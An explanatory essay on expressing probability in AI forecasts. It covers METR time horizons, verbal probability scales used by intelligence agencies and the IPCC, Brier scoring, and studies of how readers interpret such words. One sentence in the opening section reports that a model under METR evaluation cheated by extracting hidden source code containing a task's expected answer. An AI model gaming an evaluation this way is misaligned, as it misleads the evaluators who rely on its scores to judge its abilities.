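# Words, rankings and numbers in forecasts of AI

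## In what ways can a forecast say how likely something is?

Few forecasters claim to be certain, so most indicate how likely they think an event is. In writing about artificial intelligence, they usually use a verbal probability expression (a word or phrase such as "unlikely"), a ranking (an order of futures from most to least likely) or a numeric forecast (the probability of a defined event as a number, such as 30%). Much writing about the future of AI instead presents a scenario, a description of one way that events could go, without indicating how likely it is.

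### A claim that can come out false

The forms are easiest to compare on a single claim. The example here is that, by the end of 2027, some AI system will succeed four times in five at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. This claim must be defined more precisely before anyone can check it.

The wording is based on the "time horizon", a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 80%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with an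 80% horizon of eight hours need not succeed on four out of five attempts at every eight-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) pointed out. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

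The choice of tasks matters even more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a little over 3 hours by 8 May. METR published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a short news article about that update, relays a report that recent models finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, but doesn't give their success rate. So the claim may already be true on METR's tasks.

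This is far from true inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure in their favour. His figure for Google is about nine minutes.

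The claim therefore has to name its yardstick. Here is a version that does: by 31 December 2027, OpenAI will have published a success rate of at least 80% for its agents on research tasks that it estimates at four to eight hours of human work. If OpenAI stops publishing the figure, the claim counts as false. If OpenAI changes its method, the new figure counts. (OpenAI is grading its own agents here, which is a real weakness of the yardstick, but everyone can at least agree on what it published.)

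### One belief in four forms

Suppose a forecaster has looked at the jump from 13% to 35%, thinks the last stretch will be slow, and gives the claim a bit less than one chance in three.

She could write that OpenAI is *unlikely* to publish such a figure in time. This commits her to little more than thinking that it probably won't. If OpenAI publishes 85% in the summer of 2027, she can fairly answer that unlikely things happen. We can test her use of the word only over many forecasts, and even then we need an agreed reading. If 70 of 100 "unlikely" events occur, she was wrong on any reading, but if 35 occur, whether she was wrong depends on what she meant. Intelligence agencies deal with this by tying each word to a range of numbers, but most people who write about AI do not. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano,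 an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. A reader who takes "reasonable" as 5% and one who takes it as 40% would want quite different things from a government, yet both can claim to agree with him.

Her second option is to rank the claim against alternatives. She divides the highest success rate that OpenAI will have published by the deadline into three ranges: below 50%, from 50% up to 80%, and 80% or more. She ranks the middle range as most likely, the top range second and the bottom range third. Someone who holds the opposite order plainly disagrees with her. But her ranking does not show how much more likely one range is than another. The second-placed range could have a probability of 49% or 2%.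 A single outcome cannot refute the ranking either, since second-placed outcomes sometimes occur. A long run of such rankings would count against her if the outcomes she placed second came up more often than those she placed first.

A forecaster can also give a number, such as 30%. About three in ten of the claims she gives 30% should come true. If six in ten do, her probabilities were too low, and nobody can dispute what she meant. One result can't prove her wrong unless she said 0% or 100%, but it can be used to score her forecast, which isn't possible with a word or a rank alone. She can also start with a fixed probability and forecast a date or quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, with METR's measure in mind. The median expert gave a 50% probability to 2030 or earlier. For the same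 probability, the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave 2028, and the median member of the public gave 2037.

Some writers mix words and numbers. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 blog post by thezvi, puts the chance that AI that fully automates AI research will arrive in 2027 at "under 50%", but not far under. The post gives no figure for an irreversible loss of human control that year, where the stakes are higher, and calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely".

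Last, she could write a scenario. In it, OpenAI's agents start to check one another's work overnight in the spring of 2027, and by autumn they finish most day-long tasks without help. The published figure passes 80% in November, and the company stops hiring junior engineers. By writing this, she claims that it could happen, and perhaps that it is worth thinking about. Nothing OpenAI publishes can show her wrong, because she never said that the story would come true or how likely it was. Readers tend to test scenarios anyway, especially dated ones. Naam compares the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, with data from inside the companies and finds them more than a hundred times too long for real work. That is a reasonable way to test a chart with dates on it, but it doesn't show what probability, if any, the story around the chart had.

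### Belief, and the evidence behind it

The 30% in the example is a degree of belief, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly a person expects something to be true. The end of 2027 will happen only once, so the number cannot be a frequency that someone could count. A bet is one way to make the number precise. A person whose degree of belief is 30% would consider 30 cents a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim comes true. Two people with different information can hold different degrees of belief without either having made a mistake.

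A confidence level rates how good the evidence behind a probability is. Most people would give 50% to heads on a coin they have tossed a thousand times, and some would give 50% to a claim about AI because they have hardly any idea whether it is true. The belief about the coin rests on stronger evidence, so ten more tosses should barely change it, while one good measurement might move the belief about AI from 50% to 80%.

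A forecaster can also think a claim probable but have little confidence in the evidence for it. Someone who has read only Faisal's account of METR's November update, for example, could think that AI systems probably already pass the eight-hour mark on METR's tasks, but rate the evidence as poor because it is second-hand and leaves out the success rate. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's study of how fast AI is developing at the company, so outsiders can form a view of the conclusion but cannot properly judge the evidence for it. It is clearer for a forecaster in that position to give the probability she believes and rate the evidence separately than to move her number towards 50% to show doubt. If she moves it, a reader who sees 55% cannot tell whether she has strong evidence that the two outcomes are about equally likely or weak evidence that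 one is much more likely.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

One outcome shows very little about a forecaster, so the table has ten invented events, with forecasts from two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben. The squared gap is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), multiplied by itself. If Ada gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

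| Invented event | Ada | Ben | Happened? | Ada's squared gap | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab releases a new flagship model by June | 80% | 60% | yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The top score on a coding test passes 90% | 80% | 60% | yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A chip export rule takes effect on schedule | 80% | 60% | no | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A lab revises its safety policy | 80% | 60% | yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
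| A parliament holds a hearing on AI agents | 80% | 60% | yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Two leading labs merge | 20% | 40% | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A lab halts a training run for a month | 20% | 40% | yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A court orders a model off the market | 20% | 40% | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A state takes over a data centre | 20% | 40% | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| A free model leads every public ranking | 20% | 40% | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
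| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.16** | **0.20** |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the five events that Ada put at 80%, four happened, and of the five she put at 20%, one did, so her calibration on this set is perfect. Ben's is poor because his probabilities were too close to 50%. Four-fifths of the events he put at 60% happened, but only a fifth of those he put at 40% did.

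Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. Ada and Ben are equal on this measure, since both gave the same five events higher probabilities than the other five. It can be measured by pairing each of the five events that happened with each of the five that did not, which makes 25 pairs. In 16 pairs, both forecasters gave the higher probability to the event that happened. In one pair they gave it to the event that did not, and the other eight are ties. With one point for each correct pair and half a point for each tie, each forecaster scores 20 out of 25. The score depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a forecaster who ranked the ten events without giving any numbers could have earned the same score.

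The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of the squared gaps, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the stated probability and oᵢ the outcome. It responds to calibration and discrimination together. Someone who answered 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated here, since five of the ten events happened, but would have no discrimination and would score 0.25. Starting from that 0.25, Ada and Ben each gain 0.09 for separating the events into a group where 80% happened and a group where 20% did: both groups lie 0.3 from the overall rate of 50%, and 0.3² is 0.09. That gives Ada her 0.16. Ben pays back 0.04, because each of his numbers is 0.2 away from the rate at which the events occurred, and ends on 0.20. Overconfidence can cost just as much. If Ada had rounded her 80s up to 100% and her 20s down to 0%,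 her two misses would have cost a full point each, and she would have finished on 0.20 as well.

A forecaster minimizes the expected squared gap between her forecast and the outcome by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 80% and says 80%, the expected squared gap is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.20.

Ten forecasts are far too few to settle who is the better forecaster, though. Exactly four of five independent events will happen about 41% of the time if each has an 80% chance, and about 26% of the time if each has a 60% chance, so Ada's lead over Ben could easily be luck. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to compare. When a disaster fails to occur, a forecaster who had said 1% gets a squared gap of 0.0001 and one who had said 0.1% gets 0.000001, so their tenfold disagreement about the danger has almost no effect on the average.

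### Lists on which exactly one thing happens

Exactly one of the three ranges for OpenAI's success rate must turn out to be right, because the ranges are exclusive (no figure falls into two of them) and exhaustive (every possible figure falls into one). The probabilities on such a list have to add up to 100%. If the forecaster priced her three one-dollar tickets at 50, 30 and 30 cents, anyone could sell her all three for $1.10, pay out one dollar whatever happened and keep ten cents.

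When a forecast gives a probability for each of several ranges, the ranges should cover every possible result without overlapping. A prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), divided METR's highest 50% horizon into six ranges. At one point traders gave 16% to less than 6 hours, 19% to 6–8 hours, 27% to 8–12, 17% to 12–16, 13% to 16–24 and 9% to 24 or more (the total is 101% because of rounding). Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end, so a result of exactly 8 hours counts only once, and the open-ended ranges at the top and bottom catch everything else. The same figures can serve as a ranking, with 8–12 hours in first place, but a reader who saw only the ranking might not guess that traders saw a 73% chance of a result outside that range.

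A few percentiles are enough to make a list of this kind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. This means a 20% chance of anything below 15 hours, 30% for 15–24 hours, 30% for 24–40 hours and 20% for anything longer. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Even when the ranges have exact borders, the measurement can be too uncertain to place in one of them. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which overlaps all six of the market's ranges. The market could still settle, but this depended largely on its rule of using the published estimate.

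The futures that people most want to compare are harder to divide up than hours on a scale. "AI progress slows", "one company pulls far ahead" and "governments agree on limits" could all come true together, or something nobody has thought of could happen instead. Adding an entry for anything not on the list makes the list exhaustive, but somebody then has to judge how likely the unlisted futures are. That leaves two questions. What do forecasters and their readers gain or lose when the same belief appears as a word, a rank, a number or a story? And is a ranking of futures still worth anything when what actually happens may not be on the list?

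## How do intelligence agencies turn probabilities into words?

In March 1951, the American intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Their National Intelligence Estimate, a document that gives the president and senior officials the agencies' agreed view, concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent helped to found the CIA office that drafted these estimates. He recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One said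 about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

Kent found the disagreement on the board more worrying than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Everyone had accepted the same sentence, so nobody noticed that some members expected an attack and others did not. If each had written down a number, they would have found out at once. The office had produced 28 other estimates, and Kent wondered how many of those rested on the same kind of agreement.

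### Poets and mathematicians

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, decided to tie words to odds. They first collected 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers would not have picked them up anyway. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands:

- almost certain: roughly 87–99%, centred on 93%
- probable: roughly 63–87%, centred on 75%
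- chances about even: roughly 40–60%, centred on 50%
- probably not: roughly 20–40%, centred on 30%
- almost certainly not: roughly 2–12%, centred on 7%

Kent wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important matters that they could neither rule out nor put odds on, and never to modify it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests odds without stating them.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that his scheme gave language a bogus precision. They wanted to go on writing "may well" and "distinctly possible". They argued that an analyst often lacks the evidence for "probably", and that a bare "may" loses something. Kent replied that phrases like "may well" add a suggestion of odds, which the writer wants to make without having to answer for it. He agreed with them, with regret, that many readers are poets too and will miss the distinctions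 a careful writer makes.

The "mathematicians", Kent's own side, also disagreed among themselves. Analysts of aerial photographs would call a building a "possible" missile plant, for example, when the evidence made that use more likely than any other. Kent would have called it "probable". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

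A few offices pinned Kent's chart to the wall, but the agencies never adopted it. When the CIA republished Kent's essay, its introductory note said that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

### What analysts wrote instead

In her master's thesis, *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) counted how often 50 words appeared in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Wheaton (2008) reports in *Saying One Thing And Doing Another*, a blog post about her results, that she used 120 estimates, 20 from each decade. The most common word by far was "will", as in "X will happen", which appeared 717 times, or about six times per estimate. When analysts expressed doubt, they almost always used "probably" or "likely", and they never used "fifty-fifty".

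Wheaton considers the count of "will" hard to defend. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, had recently recalled telling bankers that on a scale of 1 to 10 for how good intelligence is, anything above 7 was off the agencies' scale. Ralph Hitchens, a retired analyst, commented on the post that he and his colleagues felt they owed their customers a clear best guess. Wheaton agreed but said that an analyst could give one with a probability word and a statement of confidence. I think most readers would side with Wheaton, since "probably" also expresses a clear best guess.

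The count does not show how often the analysts were right when they wrote "will", and some of those sentences may have been about things nobody seriously doubted.

*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) summarizes a study in which Friedman and Zeckhauser read 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 4% contained a percentage, odds or any other numerical expression of uncertainty, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain the forecast was. In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it soon dropped the experiment.

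### Three official scales

Intelligence agencies made word scales official policy only after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Virtually all intelligence organizations then adopted standard lists of words, according to Dhami and Mandel's *Words or numbers* (2021). The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. The British list is the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), and its current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses the yardstick in its assessments of AI. The third column shows the scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors in 2005.

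| Step | ODNI, Directive 203 | UK government, PHIA yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | exceptionally unlikely: below 1% |
| 2 | very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | very unlikely: below 10% |
| 3 | unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25–35% | unlikely: below 33% |
| 4 | roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
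| 5 | likely, probable: 55–80% | likely, probable: about 55–75% | likely: above 66% |
| 6 | very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80–90% | very likely: above 90% |
| 7 | almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | virtually certain: above 99% |

US and British intelligence agencies would call an event with a probability of 60% "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The November 2026 blog post called an irreversible loss of human control "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". That description would make no sense on the British scale, where "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" refer to different ranges of probability.

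All three scales have seven steps, but analysts use more phrases when they choose their own. Dhami showed 26 British analysts 11 circles, each with a different share coloured black, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. The analysts used about 10 phrases each on average and 145 between them, even after Dhami merged close variants. None of them wrote "realistic possibility" or "roughly even chance". The sample was small, and judging a spinner is much simpler than judging what a foreign government will do, but the result suggests that analysts who follow the official lists have to use words they wouldn't choose themselves.

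Dhami recommends more steps, all of equal width, because the American list is much coarser in the middle than at the ends. More steps would help, but equal widths would make the ends worse. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by five, while going from 61% to 65% hardly matters.

The bands also differ at their edges. The American bands touch, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and about 30 of the 100 percentage points have no term. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains that the gaps are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. But an analyst who puts a probability at 77% still has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", and one who puts it at exactly 50% has no term for it. The IPCC's narrower bands sit inside wider ones, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely",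 and the reader has to trust that the author chose the stronger term when it applied.

The American scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for a risk of one in a thousand. The British scale runs from just above 0% to just below 100%, and the IPCC has separate terms for probabilities below 1% and above 99%. None of the three has a term for complete certainty, so none includes an equivalent of "will", which American analysts used so often.

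Revising a list can also change what a word means. In the older British list that Dhami studied, "realistic possibility" covered 25–50%, and it now covers about 40–50%. Someone comparing an old assessment with a new one could see the same phrase in both and miss a change in the judgement. British analysts may use words outside the yardstick, but under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should explain what those words mean.

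### Three likely steps

The ranges cause more trouble once an argument has several steps. Suppose an analyst writes that an AI company is likely to automate most of its research by 2029, that if it does, its lead over its competitors is likely to grow beyond a year, and that if that happens, its government is likely to take control of it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred, so the probability of the whole story is their product:

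P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

On the American scale, "likely" means 55–80%. If a conclusion depends on three steps that are each "likely", its probability is between about 17% (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55) and about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion could therefore be "very unlikely", "unlikely" or a "roughly even chance", but not "likely". A reader who has agreed with all three steps may well think it is likely anyway.

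The British range gives 17% to 42%. The IPCC's "likely" has no upper limit below certainty, so three such steps put the conclusion anywhere from about 29% upwards. If the analyst had written 75%, 60% and 70% instead, anyone could have worked out that she gave the whole story 31.5%. (The government might also take control of the company for some other reason, so the chance of that event alone could be higher.)

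Kent noticed a smaller version of the problem in the phrase "we believe it is likely". On his scale, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so a reader who multiplied them would get 56%. The writer almost certainly meant 75% and added "we believe" out of modesty, so Kent counted only "likely".

### Confidence as a second rating

A probability word does not show how good the evidence is, so both governments add a confidence level. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

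Directive 203 forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government college, describes the years of confusion that led to this rule. ODNI released the paper in 2024. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had included confidence levels without explaining them. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so agencies made up their own criteria. All of them stressed the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained that they could not tell confidence from probability, and the 2015 version separated the two. The confusion continued, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

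The paper gives an example of why the two ratings are hard to keep apart. An analyst could say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it wouldn't make sense to say with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", because an analyst needs strong evidence to be almost certain of something so unusual.

An analyst can justify a very low probability with little information. With no recent reports from Sylvania, she could reasonably call an invasion tomorrow a remote chance, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. But one report of troops at the border would change her estimate, and readers need to know that. A confidence rating of "low" doesn't convey this, so the British explanatory statement is more useful here than the rating it accompanies.

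### Why agencies prefer words

According to Dhami's summary, analysts raised three objections when Alan Barnes introduced numerical probabilities in a Canadian intelligence unit. They found it hard to calculate a number for a one-off event, thought a number would look more precise than it was, and worried that managers would use the numbers to grade them. Dhami adds that people generally find words easier and more natural. The British government's official reason for using words also concerns precision. It says that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and that a figure such as 55% would look too exact.

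This is a good argument against writing "63.7%", but it doesn't show that words are better than a range. An analyst can write "55–75%", which is exactly as vague as "likely" on the British scale and much harder to misread. The government accepts this by printing the ranges beside the words in its assessments.

The difficulty of finding a number is more serious. Kent describes officials who demanded estimates of Chinese missile forces years ahead and would not accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer. His office sometimes gave them figures but labelled these as assumptions for planning. On one set of tables it printed a warning in red in case someone separated them from the text. A number could mislead here, but so could "likely", since an analyst who picks it over "highly likely" has already placed her belief within a range. If she cannot do that, none of the seven terms will help her,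 and Kent's "possible" is the honest choice. British guidance discourages "might" for a good reason, as the word lets a writer hint at a judgement without making one, but the guidance leaves her without a word for this case.

Analysts understandably worry about being graded, which gives them a reason to prefer words, but grading would help their readers. Readers can partly check forecasts made on a word scale by counting how often "likely" events happen, but they can't distinguish an analyst who believed 56% each time from one who believed 79%.

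David Mandel, a Canadian defence psychologist, criticizes the lists as arbitrary and coarse. On the American scale, an estimate that rises from 79% to 81% changes from "likely" to "very likely", but one that rises from 56% to 79% stays "likely", so a reader may never learn that it rose.

Mandel considers the coarseness worst for small probabilities. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers both one in 20 and one in 100,000. For an accident that would kill a million people, a one-in-20 chance means 50,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-100,000 chance means 10. A government might spend billions on prevention in the first case and nothing in the second.

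## What do readers make of words and of numbers?

An official scale can set what analysts should mean by "likely", but not how readers understand it. Psychologists have studied readers for more than fifty years, mostly by showing people a phrase and asking them for a number. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled 20 of these studies, covering 52 phrases, and found that different groups of people broadly agreed on the average meaning of most of them. The exception was "possible", which Kent had reserved for matters without odds. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), some people put it close to zero and others close to 50%. The average of about 37% therefore describes neither group well.

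In 2022, Vogel and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many earlier studies. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, merged its averages with three older sets of ratings to make a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, with about 336 ratings for each. The table puts "impossible" at 0%, "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%. It is useful for estimating how a group typically reads a phrase. It is less useful for a single reader, who may be far from the typical reading, and that reading also varies between groups.

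Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 members of the public what "unlikely" meant outside any sentence, and the average answer was 22%. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked the same question of Americans and Canadians who had just read a share tip, and the average was 48%. Intelligence analysts' averages were between these two figures in two small surveys that Ho, Budescu and colleagues analysed in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. The table also includes an experiment in which Budescu and colleagues used sentences from IPCC reports, and Mosteller and Youtz's averages, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) quote in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*.

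| Study | Readers | "unlikely" | "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosteller and Youtz | 20 earlier studies, pooled | 16% | 69% |
| Wintle and colleagues | general public, mostly outside the US | 22% | 75% |
| Ho and colleagues | British intelligence analysts | 28% | 74% |
| Ho and colleagues | Canadian intelligence analysts | 37% | 73% |
| Budescu and colleagues | readers of IPCC sentences | 44% | 54% |
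| Collins and Mandel | American and Canadian online panel | 48% | 63% |

The average for "unlikely" triples from the top of the table to the bottom, while the average for "likely" changes by about 20 points. Individuals also disagree more about "unlikely". When Wintle and colleagues put both words into sentences, the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread) was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One explanation they offer is that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice with "unlikely".

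Analysts also have trouble with words for extreme probabilities. Canadian analysts gave "remote chance" an average of 28%, slightly more than they gave "very unlikely". On the American scale, "remote" means 1–5%.

Earlier research reviewed by Wintle and colleagues found that people attach different numbers to the same phrase depending on how severe or memorable the consequences are, for instance whether it describes the chance of an infection or of a death. The numbers also depend on the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. Severity and base rate are hard to separate because the worst outcomes tend to be the rarest. A patient who reads that a drug "rarely" causes blindness may think of a smaller number than for headaches, because blindness is rarer, or a larger one, because blindness is much worse. Even weather forecasters who have learned to tie particular phrases to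 particular numbers vary as much as anyone when the context changes. If a report calls both a chatbot outage and a loss of human control over AI "unlikely", the word is even harder to interpret, because the loss of control has no base rate to guide readers.

People's existing views on a subject can also affect how they read words for probability. In Budescu's experiments, readings of the climate sentences correlated with ideology and with beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for sentences about foreign affairs, but they asked only where people stood between liberal and conservative, not what they thought of the policies concerned. People who fear AI probably read "a realistic possibility" of catastrophe differently from people who think the fear absurd.

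### Where to print the range

Organisations that use a word scale usually explain it in a table, which readers have to find. Budescu and colleagues showed readers IPCC sentences containing phrases from such a scale. Some readers saw only the phrases, some could also open the IPCC's table, and the rest saw the official range in brackets after each phrase. Readers' best estimates fell inside that range 21% of the time with bare phrases, 19% with the table and 30% with brackets. The table did not help, partly because people rarely opened it. In another of these experiments, readers clicked on the link about one time in eight. Brackets also did better in a later study across 24 countries.

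Still, 30% is low for readers who have the answer in front of them. The IPCC's open-ended ranges partly explain the result, since few readers would guess that "likely" extends to certainty.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the American intelligence scale, in which no range falls inside another. Their 924 participants read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers had in mind. A quarter of the participants saw only the words. The others could also see the range for each phrase by opening a table, hovering over the phrase with a mouse, or reading it in brackets.

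| How readers got the official range | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 32% | 59% |
| table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| pop-up on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Wintle and colleagues calculated the overlap by dividing the length that the two ranges share by the total length they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, they share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. A narrow range can score low even if it falls entirely inside the official one. An answer of 8–12%, for example, scores only 27%. The share of best estimates that fall inside the official range is a fairer measure for readers who give narrow answers, and it puts the four formats in the same order.

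Just under half of the people who had the table or the pop-up used it at all. Those who did came closer to the official meaning, but were still much further from it than the brackets group. The brackets group had an easier task, because a participant who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" and is asked what the authors meant can copy the figures. Their score shows that they saw the range and accepted it, but they might not remember it an hour later or use it in a decision.

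A numerical range may communicate a probability just as well without a word like "likely" beside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this on 1,202 Americans and Canadians with NATO's five-step scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%. Participants saw the scale, then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One group read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die), a second read the word with its range, and a third read the range alone. Participants' best estimates fell inside NATO's range 40% of the time with the word alone and 69% of the time with the range, whether or not the word was included.

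Adding the word to the range made no difference in this experiment, but in a medical study it made people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe the study, in which Knapp and colleagues told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they read a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them far more when the word "common" appeared beside it.

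Much of the misreading of words came from people who answered 50%. Of the participants who saw only the word, 23% gave exactly 50% as their best estimate, compared with 6% of those who saw the word and range together and 3% of those who saw only the range. About one in nine of the word group gave 50%, or within a point of it, and left no gap between their lowest and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people don't translate such words into numbers at all. These participants did no worse than others on a numeracy test. Without the 50% answers, the median readings of both words move into NATO's ranges.

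Carelessness explains some of the rest. About three in ten of the people who read only a range, such as 60–90%, then gave a best estimate outside it, which vague language can't explain. Around a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate that contradicted their own lowest or highest figure. The participants belonged to a paid online panel and answered by moving a slider. Collins and Mandel recruited through the same company, so the 48% average for "unlikely" in their study may reflect careless answers as much as any real belief that unlikely things happen half the time.

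### Fitting the scale to the reader

Ho and colleagues redrew the IPCC's scale to fit how readers understand its words. They asked Americans what four of the IPCC's phrases meant and set each border where readers were equally inclined to use either of the two neighbouring phrases. By one method, "very likely" starts at 75% instead of 90%, "likely" covers 40–75%, "unlikely" 15–40% and "very unlikely" everything below 15%. They then checked the new borders against British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences. About 43% of these readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% (Britain) and 25% (Australia) for the IPCC's own ranges.

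In the intelligence data, the benefit depends on the number of phrases in the list. Ho and colleagues built new scales from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British ones. With eight phrases, the best new scale matched 79% of the British analysts' readings, and the existing American scale matched 53%. With five phrases, the American scale matched 81% and the new ones 78% and 79%. Most of the American scale's mismatches on the longer list came from "remote chance" and "almost certain", which it defines as 1–5% and 95–99%. The eight-phrase comparison was probably unfair to the American scale, because the Canadian analysts rated each phrase against 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the British analysts did a similar task, so their answers could hardly fall within either of those narrow ranges.

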